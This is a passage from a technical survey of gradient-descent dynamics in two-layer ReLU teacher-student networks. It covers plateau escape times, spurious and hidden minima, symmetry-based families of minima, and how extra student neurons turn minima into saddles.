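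$$\Big|\,T_\varepsilon-\frac1\mu\log\frac{r_{\text{init}}^{\,\mu}}{a_{\text{init}}}\Big|\le K$$

whenever the start meets these conditions:

- The longer student weight is at most $C$ times as long as the shorter one.
- The product $r_{\text{init}}\sqrt d$ is at most $c$, and so is $r_{\text{init}}\sqrt d\,\big(1+\log(\sqrt d/r_{\text{init}})+\log d\big)$.
- The gap $a_{\text{init}}$ is at least $r_{\text{init}}/(C\sqrt d)$.
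- Both students have positive components along $b$, and their components along $u$ have opposite signs.

The condition on $r_{\text{init}}\sqrt d$ limits how far the students separate outside the teacher plane. At a random start, this separation is typically about $\sqrt d$ times the gap along $u$, because it has $d-2$ components. It grows at no more than half the gap's rate, so its square grows no faster than the gap. When the gap reaches $\varepsilon$, the squared separation outside the plane is at most of order $\varepsilon\, r_{\text{init}}\sqrt d$. If $r_{\text{init}}\sqrt d$ is small, the students separate mainly in the teacher plane. Otherwise, they could first separate outside the plane and approach the mirror-image saddle.

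If the two students start with nonzero components of opposite sign along $u$, the signs stay opposite throughout training. If one student's component fell to zero, the teacher neurons would contribute nothing to its gradient along $u$, and the other student's contribution would move it back to its original side. Li and colleagues use this to show that such a pair stays a positive distance from every mirror-image saddle. That distance can be very small if the starting components outside the plane are much larger than those along $u$.

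For Gaussian starting weights with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each coordinate, $r_{\text{init}}$ is about $\sigma\sqrt d$ and $a_{\text{init}}$ is typically of order $\sigma$. The escape time is then

$$T_\varepsilon = \Big(\frac1\mu-1\Big)\log\frac1\sigma+\frac12\log d+O(1).$$

At fixed $\sigma$, a tenfold increase in dimension adds about 1.15 units of time, whatever the teacher angle. The effect of a smaller $\sigma$ depends strongly on the angle:

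| Teacher angle $\alpha$ | $r_s$ | Separation rate in the plane, $\mu$ | Separation rate outside it, $\mu/2$ | Extra time for a tenfold smaller $\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0.755 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.6 |
| 60° | 0.881 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 4.1 |
| 30° | 0.968 | 0.17 | 0.085 | 11.2 |
| 15° | 0.992 | 0.084 | 0.042 | 25.2 |

Teacher neurons with similar directions thus produce a plateau that is long as well as very low in loss.

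The theorem covers at most 1/8 of random starts. Its sign conditions hold with that probability because the four components involved are independent and symmetric around zero. Li and colleagues leave open whether a similar bound holds with high probability.

Their experiment suggests that the logarithmic law holds more widely. They used random starts with $\sigma=10^{-4}$ and averaged five runs for each dimension and teacher angle. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the escape time grew roughly in proportion to $\log d$, with fitted slopes of 0.48 and 0.55 against the predicted 0.5. The time from escape until the student came within 0.05 of the teacher's weights, in either order, hardly changed with the dimension. Five runs per point is a small sample, but both results agree with the theory. A higher dimension delays separation because it makes the starting gap a smaller share of the starting length,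 but it has little effect once the students are apart.

### Plateaus with another activation

Physicists had described the same sequence in the 1990s for networks with an S-shaped activation. In *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks*, Saad and Solla used the error function $\mathrm{erf}(z/\sqrt2)$ and trained on one fresh random input per step. In the limit of large input dimension, they integrated the equations for the overlaps between weights.

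With three student neurons and three orthonormal teacher neurons, the student neurons quickly became nearly indistinguishable and the loss stalled. For small learning rates, the predicted loss on this plateau is 0.0203. Each student neuron then specialized in a different teacher neuron, and the loss fell towards zero. The starting overlaps were random numbers below $10^{-12}$, and the differences between them determined which student neuron specialized in which teacher neuron. The number of steps on the plateau was inversely proportional to the learning rate, as expected if small steps follow gradient flow.

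For $k$ student and $k$ teacher neurons, Saad and Solla found that small differences near the symmetric point grow by a factor of $e$ in time

$$\frac{\pi}{2k}\,(2k-1)^{1/2}(2k+1)^{3/2},$$

measured in units of gradient-flow time. For $k=2$ this is about 15.2, compared with $1/0.60\approx1.7$ for two ReLU neurons with orthogonal teachers. The activation therefore has a large effect on the length of the plateau, even though the stages are the same.

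In this older work too, gradient descent takes longer to break the symmetry as the teacher weights become more correlated, as Inoue, Park and Okada found in *On-Line Learning Theory of Soft Committee Machines with Correlated Hidden Units*. Soft committee machines are networks that add up their neurons' outputs with fixed weights of 1. With natural gradient descent, which rescales each step according to how strongly the weights affect the network's output, they found no plateau in the limit of small learning rates.

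### More ReLU neurons from a symmetric start

Theorem 7 of *An Analytical Formula of Population Gradient for two-layered ReLU network* covers any number $k$ of student neurons and orthonormal teacher neurons, but only for special starts. Each student has the form

$$w_j = x\,v_j + y\sum_{i\ne j}v_i,$$

with the same two numbers $x$ and $y$ for every $j$. Relabelling the neurons cyclically leaves this arrangement unchanged, so gradient flow preserves it, and the whole problem reduces to two equations for $x$ and $y$.

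If $0<x\le1$, $0\le y\le1$ and $x>y$ at the start, gradient flow converges to $x=1$ and $y=0$, so the student recovers the teacher. If $x$ and $y$ are equal and positive, all students are identical and remain so. They converge to a saddle at

$$x=y=\frac{1}{\pi k}\Big(\sqrt{k-1}-\arccos\frac1{\sqrt k}+\pi\Big).$$

For $k=2$ this is about 0.534, so each student has length $r_s\approx0.755$. Gradient descent avoids the saddle if $x$ exceeds $y$ by any amount, however small. Physicists call this spontaneous symmetry breaking, because the neurons end up different even though the equations are the same for all of them.

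Even when every student starts out pointing along its own teacher weight, the students take an indirect path to the teacher. In Tian's simulations from $x=10^{-3}$ and $y=0$, both $x$ and $y$ grew at first, so the students turned towards the average direction. Later $x$ kept growing while $y$ fell back to zero.

These simulations also converged faster for larger $k$. The curvature at the saddle helps to explain this. If $r$ is the length of each student there, the Hessian formulas give the separation rate within the span of the teacher weights as

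$$\frac{k^{3/2}}{2\pi r\sqrt{k-1}},$$

which is about 0.60 for $k=2$, 1.55 for $k=5$ and 3.41 for $k=10$. In Saad and Solla's networks the separation slows down as $k$ grows, with a rate of about $1/(2\pi k)$ for large $k$.

Tian also added random noise to the symmetric starts. The student still recovered the teacher unless the noise was large, and Tian conjectured that such noisy starts lead to recovery with high probability. However, choosing such a start requires knowing the teacher, because each student neuron must begin slightly more aligned with a different teacher neuron than with the others. The theorem holds even for values of $k$ at which the loss has spurious minima, since gradient flow from the symmetric starts never reaches those minima.

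## Six or more neurons: spurious minima and their structure

With six or more neurons, there are spurious minima. Safran and Shamir proved this for orthonormal teacher weights and every $n = k$ from 6 to 20. At these minima, most student weight vectors are close to their corresponding teacher vectors, but at least one points in roughly the opposite direction to its teacher vector.

### Proving that a minimum exists without a formula for it

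The stationary-point equations have no known closed-form solution for networks of this size. Safran and Shamir therefore ran gradient descent from random starts until the gradient for each student weight had length at most $10^{-9}$. The end point is nearly stationary, but a small gradient alone does not prove that a minimum is nearby, because the loss could still slope gently down to zero.

The proof needs three numbers: an upper bound $\epsilon$ on the gradient, a positive lower bound $\lambda$ on the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian, and an upper bound $B$ on the third derivative in every direction nearby. By Taylor's theorem, moving a distance $t$ from the end point $W$ in any direction $U$ of unit length gives

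$$L(W+tU) \;\ge\; L(W) - \epsilon t + \tfrac12\lambda t^2 - \tfrac16 B t^3.$$

If $25B\epsilon \le 9\lambda^2$, the right-hand side exceeds $L(W)$ at a small radius of about $2\epsilon/\lambda$. The loss is then higher everywhere on the sphere of that radius around $W$ than at $W$ itself. Because the loss is continuous, it has a lowest point in the closed ball, and that point can't be on the surface, so it is a local minimum. A bound on how much the loss can change over such a short distance shows that the loss at this minimum is above zero.

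Rounding errors could invalidate this, so Safran and Shamir checked the conditions in arithmetic with a guaranteed number of digits. The smallest eigenvalue was the hardest to check. They computed the eigenvalues and eigenvectors in ordinary arithmetic, multiplied them back together, and bounded the distance between the product and the true Hessian. By Weyl's inequality, no eigenvalue can be wrong by more than this distance. In every case they verified, the minimum was within $2\times10^{-6}$ of the computed point.

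The proof works in $k$ dimensions, but the minima remain minima in any higher dimension. At $k=6$, for example, the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix $A$, which determines the curvature in the added dimensions, is about 0.2.

The result also extends to nearly all teachers with independent Gaussian weights in high dimension, because these weights are almost orthogonal and have almost equal lengths. After a rotation and a rescaling, the loss near the minimum differs only slightly from the loss for an orthonormal teacher. The proof only requires the loss to be higher on the sphere than at its centre, which remains true after a small enough change. The probability of an exception falls exponentially with $d$. The theorem does not specify how large $d$ must be, and it does not cover random teachers with $d$ close to $k$, where the angles between weights vary widely.

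### How often gradient descent ends in one

Safran and Shamir ran gradient descent 1,000 times for each network size, with $d=k$ and a learning rate of 0.1. The table shows how many runs ended at a verified spurious minimum, with averages over those runs:

| $n=k$ | Runs ending in a spurious minimum | Smallest Hessian eigenvalue | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | 0.0047 | 0.025 |
| 8 | 12.6% | 0.021 | 0.021 |
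| 10 | 34.6% | 0.030 | 0.022 |
| 12 | 58.5% | 0.035 | 0.021 |
| 15 | 80.3% | 0.038 | 0.024 |
| 20 | 94% | 0.038 | 0.033 |

At $k=20$, another 0.9% of runs stopped at points that looked like spurious minima but failed the verification. The starting coordinates had variance $1/k$, so the starting weight vectors had length about 1. Student neurons of this length interact from the beginning, unlike the very short ones in the two-neuron analysis, so the failure rates could be different with very small starting weights.

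### The minimum at six neurons

For $k=6$, three runs failed, and all three ended at the same point up to the order of the neurons. If the first student is the one that points the wrong way, the weights are

$$w_1 = -0.6015\,v_1 + 0.2245\,(v_2+\dots+v_6),$$

$$w_2 = 0.3080\,v_1 + 0.9867\,v_2 - 0.0504\,(v_3+\dots+v_6),$$

and $w_3,\dots,w_6$ follow the pattern of $w_2$. The first student has length 0.78 and points 140 degrees away from $v_1$. Each of the others has length 1.04 and is 18 degrees from its own teacher weight, tilted towards $v_1$. Together they provide most of the output that the first student fails to produce.

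The loss at this point is 0.025, compared with 3.89 for a student network that outputs zero everywhere. The teacher outputs 2.449 and the student 2.444 on the input $x = (v_1+\dots+v_6)/\sqrt6$, which is the average direction of the teacher weights. The errors are larger along $v_1$. The teacher outputs 1 and the student 1.54 on $x=v_1$, and they output 0 and 0.60 on $x=-v_1$.

The first student stays in place because the turning forces on it cancel. The six teacher neurons turn it towards $v_1$ with a total force of 0.58. Only 0.07 of this comes from $v_1$ itself, because a teacher neuron's pull is weak at an angle of 140 degrees. Repulsion from the other five students turns it away from $v_1$ with an equal force.

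Turning $w_1$ slightly towards $v_1$ raises the loss, with curvature 0.41, because the other five students are adapted to its present direction and the turn creates more error than it removes. If the others stayed fixed, even setting $w_1$ equal to $v_1$ would raise the loss from 0.025 to about 0.38, because they would still produce the extra output along $v_1$.

The curvature is also clearly positive when any other student moves alone. The smallest eigenvalue of the full Hessian is 0.0047, so its eigenvector must move several students together. Because this eigenvalue is close to zero, a slightly different loss might have a direction of descent here.

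### Why a reversed student costs so little

Call a student reversed if it points more than 90 degrees away from its own teacher weight. To see why reversal is cheap, split the ReLU into a linear half and an absolute-value half:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \tfrac12 z + \tfrac12|z|.$$

Replacing $v_1$ with $-v_1$ leaves $|v_1\cdot x|$ unchanged, so it affects only the linear half of the network's output, which depends only on the sum of the weights. Adding a small multiple of $v_1$ to each of the other student weights can restore this sum. At the minimum for $k=6$, the student weights add up to $0.94\,v_1 + 1.01\,(v_2+\dots+v_6)$, close to the teacher's sum.

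This repair disturbs the absolute values of the other students, but the disturbance shrinks as $k$ grows. Let $x_j = v_j\cdot x$, and let $s_j$ be its sign. For large $k$, the repair is

$$w_j \approx v_j + \frac2k\,v_1 \quad (j\ge2),$$

which changes $|x_j|$ by about $\frac2k x_1 s_j$. The signs $s_j$ are independent, so these $k-1$ changes largely cancel. The reversed student can offset part of the remainder by tilting, to $w_1 \approx -v_1 + \frac{2c}{k}\sum_{j\ge2}v_j$ for some number $c$. The error of the network is then approximately

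$$\frac1k\Big(x_1\sum_{j\ge2}s_j \;-\; c\,s_1\sum_{j\ge2}x_j\Big).$$

Its mean square is $\frac1k\big(1-\frac{4c}{\pi}+c^2\big)$, which is lowest at $c=\frac2\pi$. Half of this mean square is the loss:

$$L \approx \frac1k\Big(\frac12-\frac2{\pi^2}\Big) \approx \frac{0.297}{k}.$$

The loss at this minimum thus goes to zero as the network grows, although one student neuron still points in the wrong direction. To reach $v_1$, that neuron would have to rotate by 90 degrees or shrink to zero, and along the way $|w_1\cdot x|$ would no longer match $|v_1\cdot x|$.

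### Symmetry and the families of minima

*Analytic Study of Families of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Arjevani and Field, 2021) derives this expansion rigorously, using the symmetry of the minima. When $d=k$ and the teacher weights are the coordinate vectors, reordering the students or the coordinates does not change the loss. Applying the same permutation to both also leaves the global minimum $w_j=v_j$ unchanged, for all $k!$ permutations. The spurious minimum keeps much of this symmetry, but not all of it. For $k=6$, it is unchanged by the 120 of the 720 permutations that leave neuron 1 in place.

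As with Tian's symmetric starts, symmetry reduces the number of unknowns. Finding stationary points with a given symmetry only requires solving the equations over weights with that symmetry. For $k=6$, this reduces the 36 coordinates of the student weights to five unknowns, and there are still five for every larger $k$.

In the reduced equations $k$ appears only as a parameter, so it can take any real value. Arjevani and Field solve the equations in the limit of infinite $k$, where the coordinates tend to $1$, $-1$ or $0$, and then expand the solutions in powers of $1/\sqrt k$. For $k\ge9$ they obtain these families of minima, listed here with the leading terms of the loss:

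| Reversed students | Loss for large $k$ | Number of copies |
|---|---|---|
| None (the teacher's weights) | 0 | $k!$ |
| One | $0.297/k$ | $k\cdot k!$ |
| Two | $0.595/k$ | $\binom k2 k!$ |
| Three | $0.892/k$ | $\binom k3 k!$ |
| All but two | $0.182-0.424/\sqrt k$ | $\binom k2 k!$ |
| All but one | $0.182-0.424/\sqrt k$ | $k\cdot k!$ |
| All | $0.182-0.424/\sqrt k$ | $k!$ |

The copies differ in the order of the students and in which students are reversed. Arjevani and Field also train the output weights, but these are positive at all the listed minima, so absorbing them into the student weights gives the same minima for $L$.

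The loss is proportional to the number of reversed students when there are one, two or three. This explains why the average loss in Safran and Shamir's experiments eventually rises with $k$, although each reversal adds less loss as $k$ grows. At $k=20$ one reversed student adds about 0.015, so the average of 0.033 suggests that a typical failed run had two or more reversed students.

The series also give the Hessian. With output weights fixed at 1, about half of its $k^2$ eigenvalues are close to 0.09 and about half to 0.41. Another $k-1$ are close to 0.25, and $k+1$ grow in proportion to $k$. To leading order, these values are the same at every minimum in the table, including the global one. The local curvature therefore barely indicates whether a large student network has recovered the teacher.

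Every spurious minimum that Safran and Shamir found is symmetric, with many equal coordinates. *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* records the suspicion that, when the teacher is orthonormal, all minima with nonsingular Hessians have some symmetry. Nobody has ruled out minima without any symmetry, which would be missing from the table.

### How many students end up reversed

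Huang and colleagues found the same families by studying the overlaps between weights. They integrated gradient flow for the matrices $Q$ and $R$ from $10^4$ random starts with $n=k=17$. The final losses clustered at separate levels, one for each number of reversed (or "anti-aligned") students. If we assume that all reversed students have the same overlaps with one another and with the rest, and likewise for the aligned students, the stationary-point equations reduce to 11. Their solutions match the observed levels.

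The middle column of this table gives the share of their runs that ended with each number of reversed students:

| Reversed students | Share of runs at $k=17$ | Binomial probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (recovery) | 13.09% | 13.5% |
| 1 | 27.52% | 28.7% |
| 2 | 29.05% | 28.7% |
| 3 | 18.94% | 17.9% |
| 4 | 7.55% | 7.8% |

The last column gives the results expected if each of the 17 students independently ended up reversed with probability 1/9. The agreement is close, but nothing in the theory predicts it. It implies that a single minimum attracts about one-eighth as many starts for each additional reversed student. Runs with one or two reversed students are still more common than recovery, because for every global minimum there are 17 minima with one reversed student and 136 with two.

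To produce Safran and Shamir's success rates in the same way, the probability of reversal would have to rise with $k$, from about 4% at $k=10$ to about 13% at $k=20$. Recovery thus becomes rare in larger networks because there are more student neurons that could end up reversed and each one is more likely to be.

Huang and colleagues argue that these minima are stable because the aligned students compensate, adjusting until the gradient on the reversed students vanishes. They emphasize changes in length, but changes in direction alone are enough. When they fixed the length of every student weight, 14.12% of runs reached the global minimum, about the same as without the constraint, and the spurious minima had a similar structure. At $k=6$, too, the change is mostly in direction, with the aligned students 18 degrees away from their teacher weights but only 4% longer.

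They also argue that each additional reversed student requires more compensation, until the configuration becomes unstable. This argument cannot hold for every number of reversed students, because Arjevani and Field's table includes minima at which every student is reversed.

### Hidden minima

When all students are reversed, their weights for large $k$ are approximately

$$w_j \approx -v_j + \frac2k\,(v_1+\dots+v_k).$$

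This is the teacher network after a half-turn about the average direction of its weights, which keeps the part of each weight along that direction and reverses the rest. The sum of the weights stays the same, so the linear half of the output is correct. The absolute-value terms are each slightly wrong, and their errors are correlated, so they add up to an error that does not shrink as $k$ grows. For these weights, the loss formula gives a limit of $\frac12-\frac1\pi$, or about 0.182, as $k\to\infty$.

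There are as many of these minima as global ones, yet gradient descent from the usual random starts never finds them. Arjevani (2023) therefore calls them hidden in *Hidden Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*. The name also covers the minima at which all but one or two students are reversed.

The expected loss at a random start is at least $(1-\frac2\pi)k$, which is about 7 for $k=20$ and far above the hidden minima's 0.182. A low starting loss therefore can't explain why gradient descent doesn't reach these minima. The leading terms of the Hessian don't explain it either, since they are the same at hidden and other minima.

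Arjevani computed the next terms, which differ between the two minima. With all students reversed, the smallest eigenvalue is about $0.091-0.318/\sqrt k$, and its eigenvectors span a space of about $k^2/2$ dimensions. With one reversed, it is about $0.091-0.101/\sqrt k$, and the space has $k-2$ dimensions. The points of lowest loss at each small distance from a minimum form a curve that leaves the minimum in a direction of least curvature, so the curves have different symmetries at the two minima. This distinguishes the minima but does not show why gradient descent avoids one of them.

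A simpler explanation, based on the counts at $k=17$, is that the basins of hidden minima may be too small for any experiment to detect. If the binomial pattern continued up to 17 reversed students, a run would end in a hidden minimum with probability $9^{-17}$, less than one in $10^{16}$. However, the pattern has support only up to four reversed students, so this is a long extrapolation.

Gradient descent can easily reach a hidden minimum from a suitable start. The minimum with all student neurons reversed belongs to Tian's symmetric family, with $x\approx-1+\frac2k$ and $y\approx\frac2k$. Since $x<y$, it lies outside the range of starts from which Tian's theorem guarantees recovery.

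### Three, four and five neurons

For orthonormal teachers with $k=3$, 4 or 5, no one has proved that there are no spurious minima. All of Safran and Shamir's runs at these sizes reached the global minimum. But if 0.3% of starts led to a spurious minimum, as at $k=6$, there would still be about a 5% chance that 1,000 runs all missed it. Successful runs also cannot rule out hidden minima, because gradient descent does not find these even where they exist.

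In their series analysis, Arjevani and Field treated $k$ as a real number and followed the stationary point with one reversed student down to smaller networks. It changes from a minimum to a saddle at $k\approx5.71$, so this candidate is a saddle for three, four and five neurons and a minimum from six onwards. This agrees with the experiments, in which the smallest eigenvalue fell from 0.014 at $k=7$ to 0.0047 at $k=6$. Size matters partly because, with fewer aligned students, each has to turn further from its own teacher weight to compensate for the reversed one.

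The question remains open for the other families at these sizes, because the theorem that lists them applies only for $k \ge 9$. The two-neuron proof of Li and colleagues does not carry over directly, because it first reduces the problem to three dimensions, and three orthonormal teacher weights span three dimensions on their own.

### Teachers that are not orthogonal

If the Hessian at a minimum has only positive eigenvalues, a slight change in the teacher weights moves the minimum slightly but does not remove it. *Analytic Characterization of the Hessian in Shallow ReLU Models* (2020), also by Arjevani and Field, uses this to extend its results to teachers that are nearly orthonormal. How far the teacher weights can move before the minimum disappears depends on the eigenvalues. The smallest eigenvalue at the $k=6$ minimum is 0.0047, so this minimum may persist only under small changes.

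Huang and colleagues go further and state, without proof, that the same holds whenever the teacher weights are linearly independent. When the weights are linearly dependent, spurious minima can appear with fewer neurons, as in the three-neuron planar teacher that Zimmermann and colleagues constructed.

The broadest experiments on the arrangement of the teacher neurons are those of Sandbrink and colleagues. They compared three kinds of teacher:

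- **Maximally dissimilar:** the weights point in directions as different as possible, without being exactly opposite, and half of the output weights are $+1$ and half $-1$.
- **Standard:** the weights have independent random directions, the output weights have random signs, and there are no biases.
- **Minimally dissimilar:** all weights lie within a cone of 22.5 degrees, all output weights are $+1$, and the biases are spread evenly between $-0.5$ and $0.5$.

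The experiments varied the number of teacher neurons and the input dimension between 2 and 16. In almost every setting, students with as many neurons as the teacher recovered teachers with maximally dissimilar neurons most often and those with minimally dissimilar neurons least often. This is evidence against the idea that similar neurons are easier to learn because student neurons could first learn the shared direction and then separate. Success became rarer with more teacher neurons and more common with more input dimensions.

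These teachers also differ in the signs of their output weights. When Sandbrink and colleagues gave the dissimilar teachers output weights of only one sign, or the similar teachers output weights of both signs, success rates were only slightly above those for minimally dissimilar teachers. High success rates required both varied directions and varied signs. This matters for the loss $L$, in which every output weight is 1 and only the directions can vary.

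How the students failed also depended on how similar the teacher neurons were. In these networks, a student neuron's bias can push its kink beyond all the data points, so that the neuron is either inactive on every input or linear on all of them. This failure was common when the teacher neurons were similar. When they were dissimilar, more students ended in minima where every kink stayed within the data. Only this second kind of failure is possible for $L$, because without biases every kink passes through the origin. Similar teacher neurons may therefore not be harder to learn under $L$.

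Sandbrink and colleagues isolated the effect of the angle by analysing two student and two teacher neurons with no biases, infinite Gaussian data and output weights that are always optimal. If both teacher output weights are positive, every local minimum is global, whatever the angle between the teacher neurons. If the signs differ, there are spurious minima where both student neurons align with the same teacher neuron, and the basins of these minima shrink as the angle grows. The result for positive signs is consistent with the two-neuron classification and suggests that the classification may extend to wider angles, although keeping the output weights optimal changes the training problem.

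In larger networks, the initial overlap between student and teacher weights predicted recovery, and failures with a kink outside the data, better than chance, but it predicted minima with every kink inside the data no better than chance. In the problem without biases, all failures are of this last kind, and no one has yet found a way to tell from the starting weights which students will end up reversed.

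## Extra student neurons: which spurious minima disappear

With orthonormal teachers, giving the student one neuron more than the teacher prevents most failures. Safran and Shamir ran gradient descent 1,000 times for each size of student up to 20 neurons. They checked the end points with the same computer-assisted proof as for $n=k$:

| $k$ | Failures, $n=k$ | Failures, $n=k+1$ | Average loss of failed runs, $n=k$ | Average loss of failed runs, $n=k+1$ |
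|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12.6% | 0.1% | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% | 0.022 | 0.018 |
| 12 | 58.5% | 0.3% | 0.021 | 0.016 |
| 13 | 73% | 1.5% | 0.022 | 0.038 |
| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% | 0.024 | 0.032 |
| 17 | 89.7% | 20.9% | 0.027 | 0.031 |
| 19 | 93.4% | 49.1% | 0.031 | 0.027 |

At $k=17$, one extra student neuron lowers the failure rate to roughly the rate at $k=9$ with no extra neurons. The benefit shrinks as the teacher grows, and at $k=19$ about half of the runs with one extra neuron fail. With two or more extra neurons, no run ended in a spurious minimum. Safran and Shamir conjectured that the loss has no spurious minima once $n$ is sufficiently larger than $k$.

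One extra neuron does not always remove all spurious minima. The verified end points prove that they exist at $n=k+1$ for $k=8$ and for every $k$ from 10 to 19. No spurious minima appeared in the runs at $k=9$, but if the failure rate there is also about 0.1%, 1,000 runs would all succeed more than a third of the time.

### Splitting one neuron into two

Suppose the student is at a spurious minimum and we split one of its neurons, with weight $w_i$, into two neurons with weights $\beta w_i$ and $(1-\beta)w_i$, where $0<\beta<1$. The network still computes the same function. Both new neurons are active on the same inputs as the old one, so their gradients are also zero and the new point is stationary.

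Moving the two neurons apart by $\varepsilon z$ and $-\varepsilon z$, where $z$ is a unit vector perpendicular to $w_i$, raises the network's output only near their shared hyperplane $w_i\cdot x=0$. The same is true of the two parallel students on the bisector, which are also a single neuron split in two. The loss therefore falls if the output near the hyperplane was too low on average, with each input weighted by $(z\cdot x)^2$.

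Safran and colleagues express this through the Hessian. Using the matrix $H_1$ from the curvature formulas, let

$$M_i = \sum_{j\neq i} H_1(w_i,w_j) - \sum_{j=1}^{k} H_1(w_i,v_j).$$

If $w_i$ moves alone along $z$, the curvature is $\frac12+z^\top M_i z$. After the split, the two neurons have curvatures $\frac12+\frac1\beta z^\top M_i z$ and $\frac12+\frac{1}{1-\beta}z^\top M_i z$, because $H_1$ is inversely proportional to the length of the weight. The mixed block of the Hessian is $\frac12 I$, as for any two parallel students. For opposite movements the mixed block enters with a minus sign, so the constants cancel:

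$$L(\varepsilon) = L(0) + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\beta(1-\beta)}\; z^\top M_i z + \text{smaller terms}.$$

The constant $\frac12$ comes from the increase in loss when the network's output changes on the half of the inputs that activate the neuron. Because of this increase, a point can be a minimum even if $z^\top M_i z$ is negative. The increase does not occur when two neurons move in opposite directions, so any negative eigenvalue of $M_i$ makes the split point a strict saddle.

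At the spurious minimum for $k=6$, the most negative eigenvalue of $M_i$ for the reversed student is about $-0.09$, and its eigenvector is the direction that turns the student towards its teacher weight. Turning this student alone raises the loss, but splitting it into equal halves and moving them $\varepsilon$ each in opposite directions along this eigenvector lowers the loss by about $0.18\,\varepsilon^2$.

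When $\beta$ is 0 or 1, one of the two neurons has zero weight, and the loss has a kink there. Such a point is not a minimum either, because split points arbitrarily close to it are saddles with the same loss.

### The condition on the lengths

The splitting argument needs a student neuron for which $M_i$ has a negative eigenvalue. Theorem 8 of Safran and colleagues guarantees one at any spurious minimum with $n\le k$ and

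$$\sum_{i=1}^n \|w_i\| \le k.$$

The sum of the eigenvalues of $M_i$ shows why this condition is enough. It equals

$$\operatorname{tr} M_i = \frac{d}{2\pi\|w_i\|}\Big(\sum_{j\ne i}\|w_j\|\sin\gamma_{ij} - \sum_{j=1}^k\sin\theta_{ij}\Big).$$

For orthonormal teachers, the squares of the cosines $\cos\theta_{ij}$ sum to at most 1, so the sum over teacher neurons is at least $k-1$. Let $w_i$ be the longest student weight. The other student weights then have total length at most $(1-\frac1n)k$, which is at most $k-1$ when $n\le k$. The trace is therefore never positive for the longest student. It could be zero for all the longest students only if every student weight were a teacher weight or its negative, and no spurious minimum has that form. So at least one trace is negative, which means at least one eigenvalue is negative.

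There is no proof that every minimum meets the length condition. Since $0 \le l \le \frac12$, the length equation for stationary points gives only a much weaker bound of $k$ on the length of each student weight, and so $nk$ on the total.

Safran and colleagues therefore tested the condition numerically. For every $n=k$ from 6 to 100, they ran gradient descent from 500 ordinary random starts and from 100 starts with a total length of about $2k^2$, well above the proven bound. Every minimum they found had a total length of at most $k$, and in the sizes they plotted, the totals clustered just below $k$. At $k=6$, for example, the total at the spurious minimum is 5.98. At every minimum they found, $M_i$ also had a negative eigenvalue for every student neuron, so splitting any neuron produces a saddle. This is strong evidence for the minima that gradient descent reaches, but the experiments don't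 cover the hidden minima.

### Minima that appear only with the extra neuron

Theorem 8 describes points that come from splitting a minimum of a smaller network. A larger student can also have minima of its own. The smallest one that Safran and Shamir found has $k=8$ and $n=9$:

- Seven students have length 1.01, and each is close to a different one of the teacher weights $v_1,\dots,v_7$.
- The other two have lengths 0.38 and 0.52 and point about 120 and 160 degrees away from $v_8$.

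These two students replace the single reversed student that occurs at $n=k$. They are 40 degrees apart, whereas splitting one student would give two parallel ones. The loss is 0.0206, and the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian is positive (0.0059), so this point is a strict local minimum.

Adding one neuron can eliminate this spurious minimum. The lengths of the nine student neurons add up to just under 8, so leaving out one of the seven long ones brings the sum below $k-1=7$. The trace argument then applies even though $n>k$, and splitting that long neuron in two gives a saddle for a network of ten neurons.

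*Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* proves results of this kind for whole families of minima. Arjevani and Field use the same symmetry method as for $n=k$, and their Theorem 4 covers three families:

| Reversed students at $n=k$ | One extra neuron | Two extra neurons |
|---|---|---|
| All | Saddle with $k-1$ independent directions of descent | No regular family with this symmetry |
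| One | Minimum | Saddle with at least $k-2$ directions of descent |
| All but one | Minimum | Saddle with at least $k-2$ directions of descent |

The entries for extra neurons describe the families that continue the original ones, not the points made by splitting. The results hold for large enough $k$. In practice, the family with one reversed student consists of minima for $k \ge 6$ when $n=k$, and for $k \ge 8$ with one extra neuron.

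For the family with all students reversed, the negative eigenvalue with one extra neuron tends to

$$\frac14-\frac{1+\sqrt5}{4\pi}\approx-0.0075,$$

so the loss curves down only slightly. The proof for one reversed student and two extra neurons uses Cauchy's interlacing theorem, which implies that the smallest eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix is at most the smallest eigenvalue of any block on its diagonal. Arjevani and Field take the block for the last two students, and symmetry reduces part of it to a 2 by 2 matrix. The eigenvalues of that matrix tend to about $0.81$ and $-0.12$, so the full Hessian also has an eigenvalue of about $-0.12$ or lower.

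The added neurons barely change the loss at these points. For one reversed student, it is approximately $0.297/k$ at $n=k$ and $0.267/k$ with either one or two extra neurons. The curvature changes more, with the smallest eigenvalue tending to 0.091 at $n=k$ but to only 0.0044 with one extra neuron. Arjevani and Field argue that as the minimum gets closer to becoming a saddle, other saddles move toward it and its basin shrinks. This would explain why Safran and Shamir reached this minimum only once in 1,000 runs at $k=8$, 10 and 11.

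As in the case $n=k$, the results extend to nearly orthonormal teachers. Arjevani and Field do not determine what happens to minima with two or more reversed students, and they note that two extra neurons may not be enough to remove them.

### Seventeen teacher neurons

Huang and colleagues followed these less symmetric minima numerically at $k=17$. From $10^4$ random starts each, the share of runs that reached the global minimum rose from 13.09% with 17 students to 59.29% with 18 and 99.63% with 19. They sorted the other runs by the number of anti-aligned students. The loss levels in this table come from Huang (2026), in *Mean-Field Analysis of Loss Landscapes in Overparameterized Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, a master's thesis on the same simulations:

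| Anti-aligned students | Loss, 17 students | Loss, 18 students | Share of runs, 18 students | Share of runs, 19 students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0125 | none found | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.0240 | 0.0119 | 2.10% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.0354 | 0.0195 | 10.83% | 0.31% |
| 4 | 0.0453 | 0.0263 | 8.99% | 0% |

The remaining 19% of runs with 18 students had more anti-aligned students or had not converged. To confirm the families, Huang and colleagues added the extra student's overlaps to their reduced equations, which gives five more unknowns. They found stable solutions with two or more anti-aligned students but none with exactly one. They describe the surviving minima as coupled structures that splitting a neuron or adding a zero weight cannot produce.

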